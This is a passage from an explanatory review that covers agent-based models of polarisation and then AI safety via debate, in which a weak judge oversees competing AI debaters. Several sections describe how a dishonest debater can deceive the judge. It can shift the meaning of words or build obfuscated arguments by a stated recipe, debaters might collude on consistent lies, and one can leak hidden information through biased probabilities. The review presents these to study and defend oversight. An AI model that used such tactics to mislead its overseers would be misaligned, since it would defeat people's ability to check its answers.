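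The same pattern appeared in the 2023 study, which used 12 agents who could also suspend judgement and, in its main experiment, introduced new sentences during the debate. Fortifying split even groups that began by agreeing on 80% of the sentences, and it produced some of the highest divergence in the study. When three opposed camps fortified their beliefs, they stayed almost perfectly polarised for a long time unless new sentences came up. Agents formed opinions on these at random, so members of different camps came to agree on some of them.

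These models do not specify which position is true. The rules require only that each new argument leave at least one coherent position, and that position may be wrong about everything. If a debate continues until a single position remains, all polarisation disappears, but the agents may have agreed on a falsehood. The low divergence under convert therefore does not show that the agents are accurate. Handfield and colleagues found that fortifying also keeps accuracy low, so arguing from other people's premises plausibly helps with both polarisation and accuracy, but their debates had two participants and Kopecky's had at least ten.

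Kopecky concludes that polarisation does not prove that anybody has reasoned badly, and that it may not need a remedy as long as people keep talking. Geologists were polarised in the early twentieth century but came to agree when they had better data. Polarised groups have an advantage when they vote on each sentence separately. In simulations of such votes, Kopecky and Betz found that the risk of an inconsistent result rises strongly with the diversity of opinions but not with polarisation.

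Suppose three engineers agree that *r* follows from *p* and *q*. One accepts *p*, *q* and *r*, another accepts only *p*, and the third accepts only *q*. Each engineer is consistent, but the majority accepts *p* and *q* and rejects *r*. This cannot happen when a group splits into two camps that each agree internally, because the majority view is then the larger camp's view, though that view may still be wrong.

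### Comparing a group with an ideal observer

*A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) presents NormAN, a framework for building models that do specify whether the disputed hypothesis is true. Each model starts with a hypothesis, possible pieces of evidence, and the probabilities that connect them. The program first sets the hypothesis as true or false, then uses these probabilities to generate the evidence. In one example, the hypothesis is that a patient has lung cancer. If 20% of patients with lung cancer have bronchitis, a simulated patient with lung cancer has a 20% chance of bronchitis.

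All agents start with the same belief, and each learns some of the evidence. In each round, an agent may look for more evidence and may pass one item to the agents it is connected to. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, using the correct probabilities and never counting the same item twice. Agents therefore disagree only when they have different evidence.

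The program also calculates the "optimal posterior", the belief of an ideal agent who has all the evidence. A group can therefore be judged against both the truth and this ideal belief. A group that matches the ideal agent can still be wrong, because a healthy patient may happen to have several alarming symptoms. If the group falls short of the ideal agent, the cause is how the evidence spread.

Assaad and colleagues compared three rules for choosing which item of evidence to share. Each simulation had 50 agents, who were all connected to each other and started with one item each. Under the first rule, agents shared a random item and reached a consensus. Under the second, they usually shared the item they had heard most recently, and reached a consensus more slowly. Under the third, they shared the item that most strongly supported their current view, and settled into two camps that each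 kept repeating their own best evidence. These were single illustrative runs, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs.

Sharing only one's strongest evidence is a sensible way to save time, but it can leave weaker evidence unheard. Suppose two engineers, Anna and Ben, start with even odds that a bridge is safe, and each has two findings, all four of them independent. Anna knows of a load test that multiplies the odds by four and a repair that doubles them, so she is 89% sure the bridge is safe. Ben knows of a crack that divides the odds by four and rust that halves them, so he is 11% sure. Anna tells Ben about the load test, Ben tells Anna about the crack, and they end up 67% and 33% sure. After that they repeat themselves, because each still considers the same finding the strongest. If they had also mentioned the repair and the rust, both would have been 50% sure, like the ideal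 agent.

The same rule can produce an error without any disagreement. Suppose three engineers all know about the load test, and each also knows of a different defect that halves the odds that the bridge is safe. All three are 67% sure that it is safe. Since they lean towards "safe", each tells the others about the load test, which they already know about, so they learn nothing. An ideal agent who knew about the test and all three defects would be only 33% sure. Because the engineers agree, a measure of polarisation would not detect their error.

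A group may also become more extreme because it is learning. Psychologists have long observed that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned. Assaad and colleagues reproduced this in most runs of their model, even with a network designed with three possible findings for the hypothesis and three equally strong ones against. If the hypothesis is true, evidence for it is more likely to turn up than equally strong evidence against it. The group's initial leaning therefore gives some indication of what the rest of the evidence will show. Larger groups shifted more sharply, and groups with fewer connections shifted less because the evidence spread more slowly.

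For example, if three engineers each have a different, independent finding that doubles the odds, each is 67% sure that the bridge is safe. After they share their findings, the odds are eight to one, and all three are 89% sure. Before talking, they held the same opinions as the three engineers who each knew of a defect, but the combined evidence supports 89% confidence here and 33% in the defect case. Averaging their opinions would give 67% both times. *Opinion Averaging versus Argument Exchange* (Hahn, Assaad and Burton, 2024) uses simulations to examine when averages depart from the ideal belief in this way.

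NormAN's agents are unusually well placed to learn because they never lie and all know how strongly each piece of evidence counts. Assaad and colleagues expect agreement to be much harder to reach when people have different ideas of how the world works, because they may disagree even with the same evidence. Judging evidence by whether one likes its conclusion would add more error.

### Agents that write their own arguments

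In all these models, reasons are numbers or symbols. Betz (2021), in *Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics*, tested whether the results hold for arguments in English. His 20 agents discussed legalising drugs, starting with posts from a pool of 660 taken from the debating website Kialo. Each agent could keep about eight posts in mind. To find an agent's opinion, Betz gave these posts to GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, and measured how likely it was to continue with a claim for legalisation compared with a claim against it.

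Betz compared four ways for agents to select the posts they took in. Agents selected posts at random, selected posts from others with similar opinions, favored posts that confirmed their own opinion, or took posts from a partner, with more similar partners more likely to be picked. The last two methods imitate the models of Singer and colleagues and of Mäs and Flache. In some simulations the agents only passed on existing posts, and in others they also wrote new ones, in either a predictable or a more adventurous style. Betz ran 150 simulations for each of the 12 combinations of selection method and posting behavior.

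When agents only passed posts on, the formal results broadly held. After 150 steps, about 6% of agents belonged to a cluster of similar opinions with random uptake, compared with more than 70% when agents preferred similar partners. With that preference, a significant share of the groups split into two camps or reached full consensus. Support for Singer and colleagues' result was weaker. Clustering increased when agents preferred posts that confirmed their opinion, but very few groups split cleanly in two. To save computing time, Betz simplified this rule so that agents compared only a small sample of posts, which may have weakened its effect.

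When agents wrote their own posts, their writing style affected the outcome far more than how they chose what to read. With predictable writers, over 90% of agents belonged to a cluster and more than 70% of discussions ended in full consensus, while fewer than 2% did with adventurous writers. Models with a fixed stock of reasons cannot reproduce this effect because their agents cannot invent or rephrase arguments.

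However, part of the consensus may come from the prompts. Before each new post, GPT-2 received a prompt in which the agent said it more or less agreed with its peers. The simulation also has no correct answer about drugs, so it measures agreement and polarisation but not error.

Betz studied one topic with GPT-2, a language model now several generations old, and called for tests on other topics and over longer periods. Kopecky's simulations and NormAN do not provide those tests, because their agents exchange formal arguments or ready-made evidence. The finding about writing style therefore comes from that model alone, and newer models, which follow instructions and construct arguments much better, may behave differently.

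## How a weak judge can settle a hard question through debate

Kovařík and Carey expected debate to work better if debaters could make broad claims for an opponent to challenge, instead of only revealing single facts. Such claims let a judge settle questions much too large to work through alone. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, describes how large those questions can be.

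### Halving a disagreement

Suppose a council has paid 1,024 invoices for bridge repairs, and a councillor wants to know the total. Alice claims it is £512,000. Bob says it is £511,000, and he is right. The councillor has time to look at only one invoice.

Alice has to split her total into a figure for the first 512 invoices and a figure for the other 512. She gives £256,000 for each, and the councillor checks that these add up to £512,000. Since her total is wrong, at least one of the two figures must also be wrong. Bob has added up the invoices and knows that the second half comes to only £255,000, so he challenges Alice's figure for that half. She then has to split it into figures for two sets of 256 invoices, Bob again challenges a wrong one, and they repeat this until, after ten rounds, they disagree about a single invoice. Alice has had to claim, say, that it is for £1,500, and the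 councillor can see that it is for £500.

If Alice's total had been right, she could have given true figures throughout, and the last invoice would have matched her claim whichever halves Bob challenged. So the honest debater can always win, whether that is Alice or Bob.

The councillor does ten additions and reads one invoice. Doubling the number of invoices adds only one round, so about a million invoices would take twenty rounds. The single check is informative because Bob directs the councillor to that invoice. If Alice had lied about only one invoice and the councillor had picked one at random, the councillor would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the lie.

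Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes below a very large number. Alice states how many primes there are in the whole range and in its lower half, and Bob says which half she has miscounted. They repeat this on the disputed half until one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If the range includes every number of up to 100 binary digits, the debate takes about 100 rounds, although nobody could check all of the roughly 10³⁰ numbers.

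### The 2018 theorem

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. They call an amount of time or memory polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Three classes matter here:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems where a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, such as whether a large sudoku has a solution.
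- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

PSPACE includes NP, which includes P, and researchers generally believe that each is much larger than the next. One problem in PSPACE is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game like Go, on a board of any size, if the number of turns is polynomial in the board's size.

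Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Without help, this judge can solve problems in P. If one adviser supplies a proof for it to check, it can solve problems in NP. They prove that with two debaters, the judge can solve any problem in PSPACE. For each such problem, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right verdict after a debate with polynomially many turns, provided that both sides play optimally.

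The proof relies on a known fact about PSPACE. Every question in it can be rewritten in the form

∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1,

where *q* is the question and *H* is a check that takes polynomial time. In words, there is a first statement *x*₁ such that for every reply *x*₂ there is a further statement *x*₃, and so on, such that the check succeeds at the end. This is the same as saying that the first speaker has a winning strategy in a game where *H* decides the winner. If the answer is "yes", Alice can win whatever Bob says. If it is "no", Bob always has a reply that defeats her.

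If each debater in this game can choose between 100 statements at every turn, there are a trillion possible six-turn debates, and the judge hears only one. That one is enough to settle the question if the honest side plays perfectly. Similarly, an amateur can watch two Go professionals play and, without understanding the moves, learn which is probably stronger by counting the score at the end.

Debates of this kind cannot settle questions outside PSPACE. A computer could work out who wins by trying every possible debate in turn. It could reuse the same memory each time, so it would never need much more memory than one debate takes up.

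The mathematics predates the proposal to train AI systems with it. The idea of very powerful provers convincing a polynomial-time judge goes back to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Irving and colleagues call their use of the theorem an analogy, because they do not expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE and human judges are not algorithms. The theorem shows that a judge's limited ability does not by itself rule out supervising much more capable debaters.

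### An early experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues also tested debate on images of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels that were not black. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. This network judged debates between two programs that could see the whole image. One program named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could not misreport, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels.

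Accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The test was demanding because an image counted as a success only if the honest program beat all nine possible lies. Having to commit to a digit at the start made lying much harder. When the liar did not have to name one in advance, and won if the judge picked any wrong digit, accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

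Many of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suggest that these lies succeeded because debaters could not reveal black pixels. An honest debater could have refuted a false claim of an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have a white stroke.

The experiment provides little evidence about the theorem. The debaters only chose which true facts to disclose, and neither could make a broad claim and defend it by breaking it into smaller ones. A search program picked their moves by testing thousands of continuations on the judge, so they did not learn to debate. The result was an early sign that competition can help a poorly informed judge, but the debates used no language and the debaters could not present false evidence.

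### Questioning copies of a debater

The halving method requires Alice to state exactly what she claims about each half, which is easy for sums of money but hard for many other claims. In 2020, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported in *Writeup* that dishonest debaters in their trials with people exploited ambiguous wording.

One debate was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but the displacement does not increase. The dishonest debater could switch to whichever meaning defended the step under attack.

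Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination. The honest debater may question copies of the opponent that have seen the debate only up to the claim in question. This is easy with an AI model, since one can rerun it without the later messages. If the copies consistently say that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater knows which step to attack. If they give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

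Cross-examination also extends the theorem to computations whose memory is too large for the judge to read. Suppose Alice claims to know the result of such a computation. She cannot describe its halfway state in full, so Bob cannot show which half contains the mistake. With cross-examination, he can ask separate copies of Alice about single digits of that state. The copies cannot consult each other, so they can safely answer only as if Alice had written everything down at the start.

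In effect, this commits Alice to a document that may be exponentially long but that nobody ever writes. Debate can then settle problems in NEXP, the class where a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP includes PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues worried about how AI systems would learn to play this game. A debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, but has to be predictable to its other copies. They suspected that the game has no equilibrium.

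### Debaters with limited computing power

Both results assume that debaters have unlimited computing power. If the honest debater could win only by searching through every possible solution, the theorem would still hold, but no real system could carry out that search. The dishonest debater might then have the easier task.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that avoid this problem. If a task takes *T* steps to solve, the honest debater can win in time at most about *T* log *T*, only slightly more than *T*, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The judge is also efficient, and the number of human judgements it needs does not grow with *T*.

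In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob points to one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. With the council's invoices, this takes one round instead of ten. Alice would write 1,024 running totals and Bob would name a line. The councillor would then add that line's invoice to the previous total and compare the result with Alice's total.

| Version | Honest debater's computing power | What the judge examines | Problems covered |
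|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, 2018 | Unlimited | A debate of polynomial length | PSPACE |
| With cross-examination, 2020 | Unlimited | A debate of polynomial length, including copies' answers | NEXP |
| Doubly-efficient, 2024 | Slightly more than doing the task once | One disputed step | Tasks with a written record of polynomial length |

The drawback is that somebody must be able to write out the work in full, in steps that people could check given enough time. Alice may propose a solution without being able to explain how she found it, but she must then give a complete argument that it works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains that the 2024 method avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up recursion, the repeated splitting of claims that makes the earlier debates so powerful.

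### Human judgement as a noisy source of answers

Some steps require human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions say to leave out studies with clear flaws in their methods, and people will disagree about which studies those are. They therefore model human judgement as an oracle, a source that the debaters and the judge can query without seeing how it produces its answers. Each query returns the answer of a randomly chosen person.

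The debaters consult the oracle by predicting what people would say, while the judge asks real people. Suppose Alice says that three quarters of people would consider a particular study flawed. If Bob challenges this, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who say "flawed" is close enough to three quarters.

If Bob does not object, the review must continue with one of the two answers, but Alice cannot be allowed to choose which. Irving and colleagues had warned that in a simulation with random events, a dishonest debater could pick outcomes that each look plausible but together are extremely unlikely. In the 2024 protocol, each debater names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.81 give 0.43. Since 0.43 is below Alice's 0.75, the review treats the study as flawed. Every result is equally likely as long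 as at least one debater picks at random, so neither can rig it alone.

Holland and colleagues used this protocol to show that a debater can leak hidden information by slightly biasing the stated probabilities. Small inaccuracies are unavoidable, so the theorem covers only tasks that tolerate them. If every probability changes by at most δ, the chance of a final "yes" must change by less than *K* times δ, for some constant *K*. Surveying residents to find what share support a bridge closure easily meets this condition, but surveying them to find whether the number of supporters is odd does not, because a single changed answer reverses the result.

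The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes errors rarer. The number of human answers needed grows with *K*² and does not depend on how long the task is, but with *K* = 1, the published formula requires about 20 million answers to settle one challenge. The researchers chose their constants to make the proof work, and a practical version could presumably need far fewer answers, but the theorem does not show that people could feasibly provide enough of them.

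### Why have an opponent at all?

Complexity theorists proved in the early 1990s that a single untrusted prover, with no opponent, can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true answer in PSPACE if the judge may ask random questions. But the proof requires a precise mathematical description of every step, which nobody has for human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem fails when a computation can consult an arbitrary oracle. Competing debaters get around this because one of them can direct the judge to the oracle answer that matters.

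*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that two AI models may differ in ability and that both may be untruthful. It gives methods for a single prover that work if the oracle has a certain algebraic structure, or if a small share of wrong answers from the oracle would not change the result. The second condition helps because it makes random checks effective. If Alice can reach a false conclusion only by misreporting at least 10% of the answers, a judge who checks 44 of them at random has a 99% chance of finding a lie. If one false answer is enough to change the result, random checks are almost useless, and the judge needs someone like Bob.

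### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, or binary digits, that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. This number includes bits of both the question and the debate, but the full debate can be far longer than the part the judge inspects.

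An upper limit on how many bits the judge must read comes from treating a computation as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one he says is wrong. In a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for its output and two inputs. For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits.

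The judge cannot manage with many fewer readings. After reading each bit, the judge can look in one of two places, depending on the bit's value, so there are fewer than 2^ℓ places it could reach in ℓ readings. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, which takes at least log₂ *n* readings. Letting the judge choose places at random and make some mistakes reduces this by at most about three readings.

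The main theorem is that the problems a judge can settle by reading some fixed multiple of log *n* bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a helper text of polynomial length, which may depend on the question's length but not on its content. One half of the proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own calculation. The debaters hold an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob may challenge one step of it. The other half uses the fact that a judge who reads so few bits can follow a table of polynomial size that lists where to look next. This table serves as the helper text.

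In the 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that about 20 readings are enough for a question of a million bits, however hard it is. But 20 is close to the minimum, and harder questions can take several times as many. A circuit with a million million gates would require 43 by their method. That is still very few, but a judgement can take much more work than reading a bit. Deciding whether a study is flawed, for example, may take an hour and training in statistics. The results also assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and the researchers leave open whether so few readings would be enough without it.

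### Whether debaters can learn to win

A winning strategy is useful for training only if the debaters can find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the earlier theorems assume the debaters already know how the judge will decide. In their model, the debaters know only a set of possible judges and have to learn from verdicts, without ever being told the correct answer. Questions arrive one at a time. For each question, one debater proposes an answer, the two exchange arguments, and the judge rules.

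Lechner and colleagues constructed problems that opposed debaters never learn to solve, although cooperating debaters would make only a fixed number of mistakes. One plausible reason is that an opponent trying to win need not make the arguments that would teach the proposer most about the judge. The result doesn't show that developers should simply reward cooperation, because the cooperating debaters in the model share the aim of giving correct answers, and a training process based only on verdicts cannot reward that aim directly. Irving and colleagues feared that if both debaters could be rewarded at once, they might agree on consistent lies.

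In this model, a few wrong verdicts can also cause many extra mistakes. In ordinary learning of this kind, where a learner sees the correct answer after each guess, *k* wrong labels lead to about *k* extra mistakes plus a smaller term. Lechner and colleagues found debate problems where the best learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to *d* times *k* when the judge errs in *k* debates. These problems were built as worst cases, and typical ones may be less sensitive to the judge's errors.

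### What the theorems assume

The honest side has to play almost perfectly. Suppose Alice has lied about one of the 1,024 invoices and Bob picks the wrong half in 5% of rounds. He has to choose correctly ten times in a row, so he catches her in about 60% of debates. With a million invoices and twenty rounds, that falls to about 36%. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters who play nearly optimally would still be mostly honest, but called this hope "far from a solid argument".

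The judge also has to be right about the final step, because the verdict depends on it. Suppose the councillor reads one supplier's handwritten 1s as 7s. Alice can overstate the total by £600 and, round by round, assign the whole error to a £100 invoice from that supplier. Bob can only lead the councillor to that invoice, where the councillor will read £700 and side with Alice. The 2024 paper leaves open whether debate can work with an oracle that is wrong about some questions.

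Finally, the claim has to split into steps the judge can check. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which the debaters end up arguing over one inference between statements full of unfamiliar terms. A judge may be able to see that the inference is valid without knowing what the terms mean, but Irving and colleagues did not know how well people can do this. They also noted that splitting works perfectly when the parts combine by addition, as invoices do, but may not work for other ways of weighing evidence. The fairness of a lorry route, for instance, is not a sum of separate facts about each house.

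Even when every step is checkable, the honest debater has to find the false one. Bob can do this by adding up the invoices himself. For some arguments, neither debater has a feasible way to find the false step.

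## Arguments too large for anyone to find the flaw

Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to stop dishonest debaters from changing the meaning of their words during a debate. But Barnes and Christiano (2020) report in *Debate update* that the group's trials also exposed a harder problem: a dishonest debater can often construct an obfuscated argument, one that both sides know is wrong although neither can find the error.

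In the trials, people debated physics problems, such as what happens to a floating iceberg or to a train on a circular track. The dishonest debater split a wrong answer into sub-claims, then split those again to make a tree of claims. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaws in these trees without looking at every claim. At the early branches, the honest debater could not tell which half contained the mistake, so they could not do what Bob does with the council's invoices.

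### A number that nobody can factor

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published those primes, but quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors smaller than itself. Bob runs one of these tests, gets the answer that it does, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. Alice picks a number *X* and makes two claims:

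- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above *X*.

Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. But Alice has chosen *X* so that each seems about equally likely to be true, so Bob cannot tell which to attack. If he could always tell, he could factor the number in about a thousand steps by repeatedly halving the range.

Alice can answer Bob's proof in the same way, by saying that one of its steps must be wrong but she doesn't know which. If the judge follows either argument down to a small claim, one debater will be certain of it and the other will call it very probably true. The small claims are all true in Bob's argument and almost all true in Alice's, so the judge would have to come upon an actual factor to see the difference.

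Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular example would defeat debate. Bob might convince the judge that checking his proof is much easier than factoring the number. Alice's failure to find a mistake in the proof would be good evidence that it contains none, while Bob's failure to find a factor would show very little. But they add that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, and that the physics arguments were harder to tell apart.

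*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a way for Bob to catch Alice bluffing by giving her a related problem whose answer he already knows. For instance, he could choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask her which range contains a factor of the product. If she can't say, her confidence about the factors of RSA-2048 gives him little reason to believe her. The method works for some kinds of problem and fails for others, and it is hard to see how Bob would come up with suitable problems about icebergs.

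### A recipe for obfuscated arguments

A debater can construct such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. In a method Barnes and Christiano describe, the debater starts with any answer they have to defend and picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to help the debater's case if the judge accepts it. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports the answer, and repeats the procedure for each new claim.

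After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make the wrong answer easy to defend.

Formal logic provides an exact version of this problem. Suppose *F* is false, and Alice picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as not. She claims both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, her second claim is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, her first claim is false but her second is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first part is false. Exactly one of her claims is therefore false in either case.

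She can defend *A* in the same way by picking another uncertain statement *B*. She claims "if *B*, then *A*" and that *A* follows from that conditional. After she does the same for her other claim, she has four claims. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

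### Why the judge cannot tell the difference

A judge who distrusted every long argument in which each step matters would also distrust some honest ones. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for honest answers to the physics problems. The trees already contained around 30 claims with less than half of each filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a small claim to favour the honest side. If an argument has 100 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 37%.

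Suppose a judge hears two arguments of 1,000 steps, an honest one that is entirely correct and a dishonest one with a single false step. In both cases, the opponent says there is a mistake but cannot point to it. If the judge checks ten random steps in each argument, there is a 99% chance of finding no mistake in either.

The judge might also ask whether a debater's argument matches their real reasons for believing the answer, but this may not help because experts often rely on shortcuts learned from experience. A physicist may sense that one approach to a problem will get messy and another will not, without being able to justify this to a layperson. In a debate, the physicist has to replace the shortcut with a longer argument, which may be so unlike their own reasoning that they could not find a mistake in it either.

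The evidence comes from a small group of people working on one subject. When a reader asked in the comments on the post whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. Barnes and Christiano are also less sure how useful these arguments are in unstructured debates, where a dishonest debater can more easily win by being vague or changing the subject.

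If they are right, a judge can trust an argument in only two situations, unless the debaters can reliably find flaws. Either the argument is short enough for someone to check all of it, or its conclusion can be wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. Doubly-efficient debate relies on the first by having Alice write out all her work, but this can take a very large number of steps. Suppose an AI system reaches an answer in 1,000 steps, and explaining each step to a person takes another 1,000. The full explanation is a million steps long, while a debate that expands only one disputed step needs about 2,000. But if Alice can hide one error among 1,000 steps that neither debater can evaluate, Bob has to expand them all, and the debate also takes about a million steps.

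*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs before developers can rely on it.

### Making Alice point to the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes who has to find the error. Alice, the prover, still splits claims into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely they are to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. A debate goes as follows:

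1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into sub-claims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
4. The judge's program works out what Bob's new probabilities imply about the original claim. If they differ from his earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points on average. If they differ in the other direction, she loses points.
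5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. When they reach a claim small enough to judge directly, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new probabilities in the scoring.

Alice also gets a small starting reward if her first answer matches a random draw from Bob's first probability. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and later rounds are worth more than earlier ones.

Suppose Alice is lying and her argument requires ten sub-claims to all be true. One is false, but neither debater has any idea which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to guess and would be right 10% of the time. Under the new rules, he says that the main claim is certainly false and that each sub-claim has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, before the weighting for the round, so on average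 she gains nothing from the obfuscation.

### Why true arguments must be stable

Now suppose all ten sub-claims are true, and Bob is the one lying. He can give the same probabilities as before. He is completely wrong about the main claim, but when Alice picks a sub-claim, he is wrong by only 0.1. With a hundred sub-claims, he could be wrong by as little as 0.01 on each, so Alice would gain very little from making a correct argument.

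Alice does better with an argument that can survive a few mistakes. Suppose she has ten favourable inspection reports, and everyone agrees that the bridge is safe if at least six are correct. If Bob says the bridge is certainly unsafe, he has to say it is certain that at least five reports are wrong. He must then give at least one report a 50% or higher chance of being wrong, and Alice can pick that one.

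The stability condition expresses this difference as a number, *ρ*. A split is *ρ*-stable if, for any ε, the conclusion has at most a *ρ* × ε chance of being wrong when each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. *ρ* is 10 for the ten sub-claims that must all be true and 2 for the inspection reports.

The protocol has two guarantees, for debates with *d* levels of splitting:

- **Completeness:** If Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her splits are *ρ*-stable, she can expect a score of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does.
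- **Soundness:** For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average score to 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. It requires somewhat more computing power than hers.

An Alice who answers 60% of questions correctly can therefore get only about 60% of the score that honesty would guarantee. Soundness, meaning that she cannot gain on average by being dishonest, holds even if her arguments are unstable and nobody can evaluate her sub-claims. But without stability, an honest Alice may not get credit for a correct answer.

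This guarantee holds only on average, so the judge may still be misled about a particular question. It also establishes only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The proof constructs one by starting with uniform probabilities and repeatedly adjusting them until Alice has no significant way to exploit them. Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires the correct answers, but the resulting strategy is small enough for Bob to use if training can find it. Bob must also be able to draw on Alice's abilities, which is reasonable if both are copies of one model, but not if Alice is much more capable.

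### The correction of July 2026

The researchers published a corrected version of the proof in July 2026. The error concerned the difference between conditional and marginal probabilities. Suppose Bob is sure that exactly one of two sub-claims is true but has no idea which. The marginal probability of the second sub-claim, meaning its overall chance of being true, is 50%. Its conditional probability is 0% if the first is true and 100% if the first is false.

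In the corrected protocol, Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. When Alice picks a sub-claim, the next round starts from its marginal probability. The stability condition also limits errors in marginal probabilities, so if Bob is badly wrong about a claim that Alice has split in a stable way, he must be noticeably wrong about a marginal probability that she can challenge.

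The corrected version still proves completeness and soundness, but Bob's task grows quickly with the number of sub-claims. Ten sub-claims have 1,024 possible combinations, and the limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* sub-claims, which is about a billion when *q* is ten. The guarantee is therefore practical only when Alice splits each claim into a few sub-claims.

### How much of the problem remains

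In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol to other researchers on an online forum. Barnes replied that the technical work was impressive but should not much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The problem in the 2020 post was how to tell long honest arguments from long dishonest ones. Prover-estimator debate does not do this, since an unstable argument may earn little whether it is true or false. Barnes had never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

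Another researcher thought the result should change many people's views, because the only remaining problem was that the method might miss some true answers. The disagreement is partly about what debate is for. The result helps a developer who wants to avoid rewarding lies, but it may help much less if the developer needs to learn everything a model knows.

How much less depends on how often true answers have stable arguments. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in the 2020 trials had used poor tactics and could have drawn more on independent lines of evidence. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* shows that a majority vote over enough independent evidence can turn an unstable argument into a stable one. But the protocol does not check that the evidence is independent. If ten inspectors copied their findings from the same report, one mistake in that report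 could make all ten wrong. When debaters use this voting technique, safety and usefulness both depend on someone establishing by other means that the evidence is independent.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the split is too sensitive to small errors, Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, without needing to know which are false, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.

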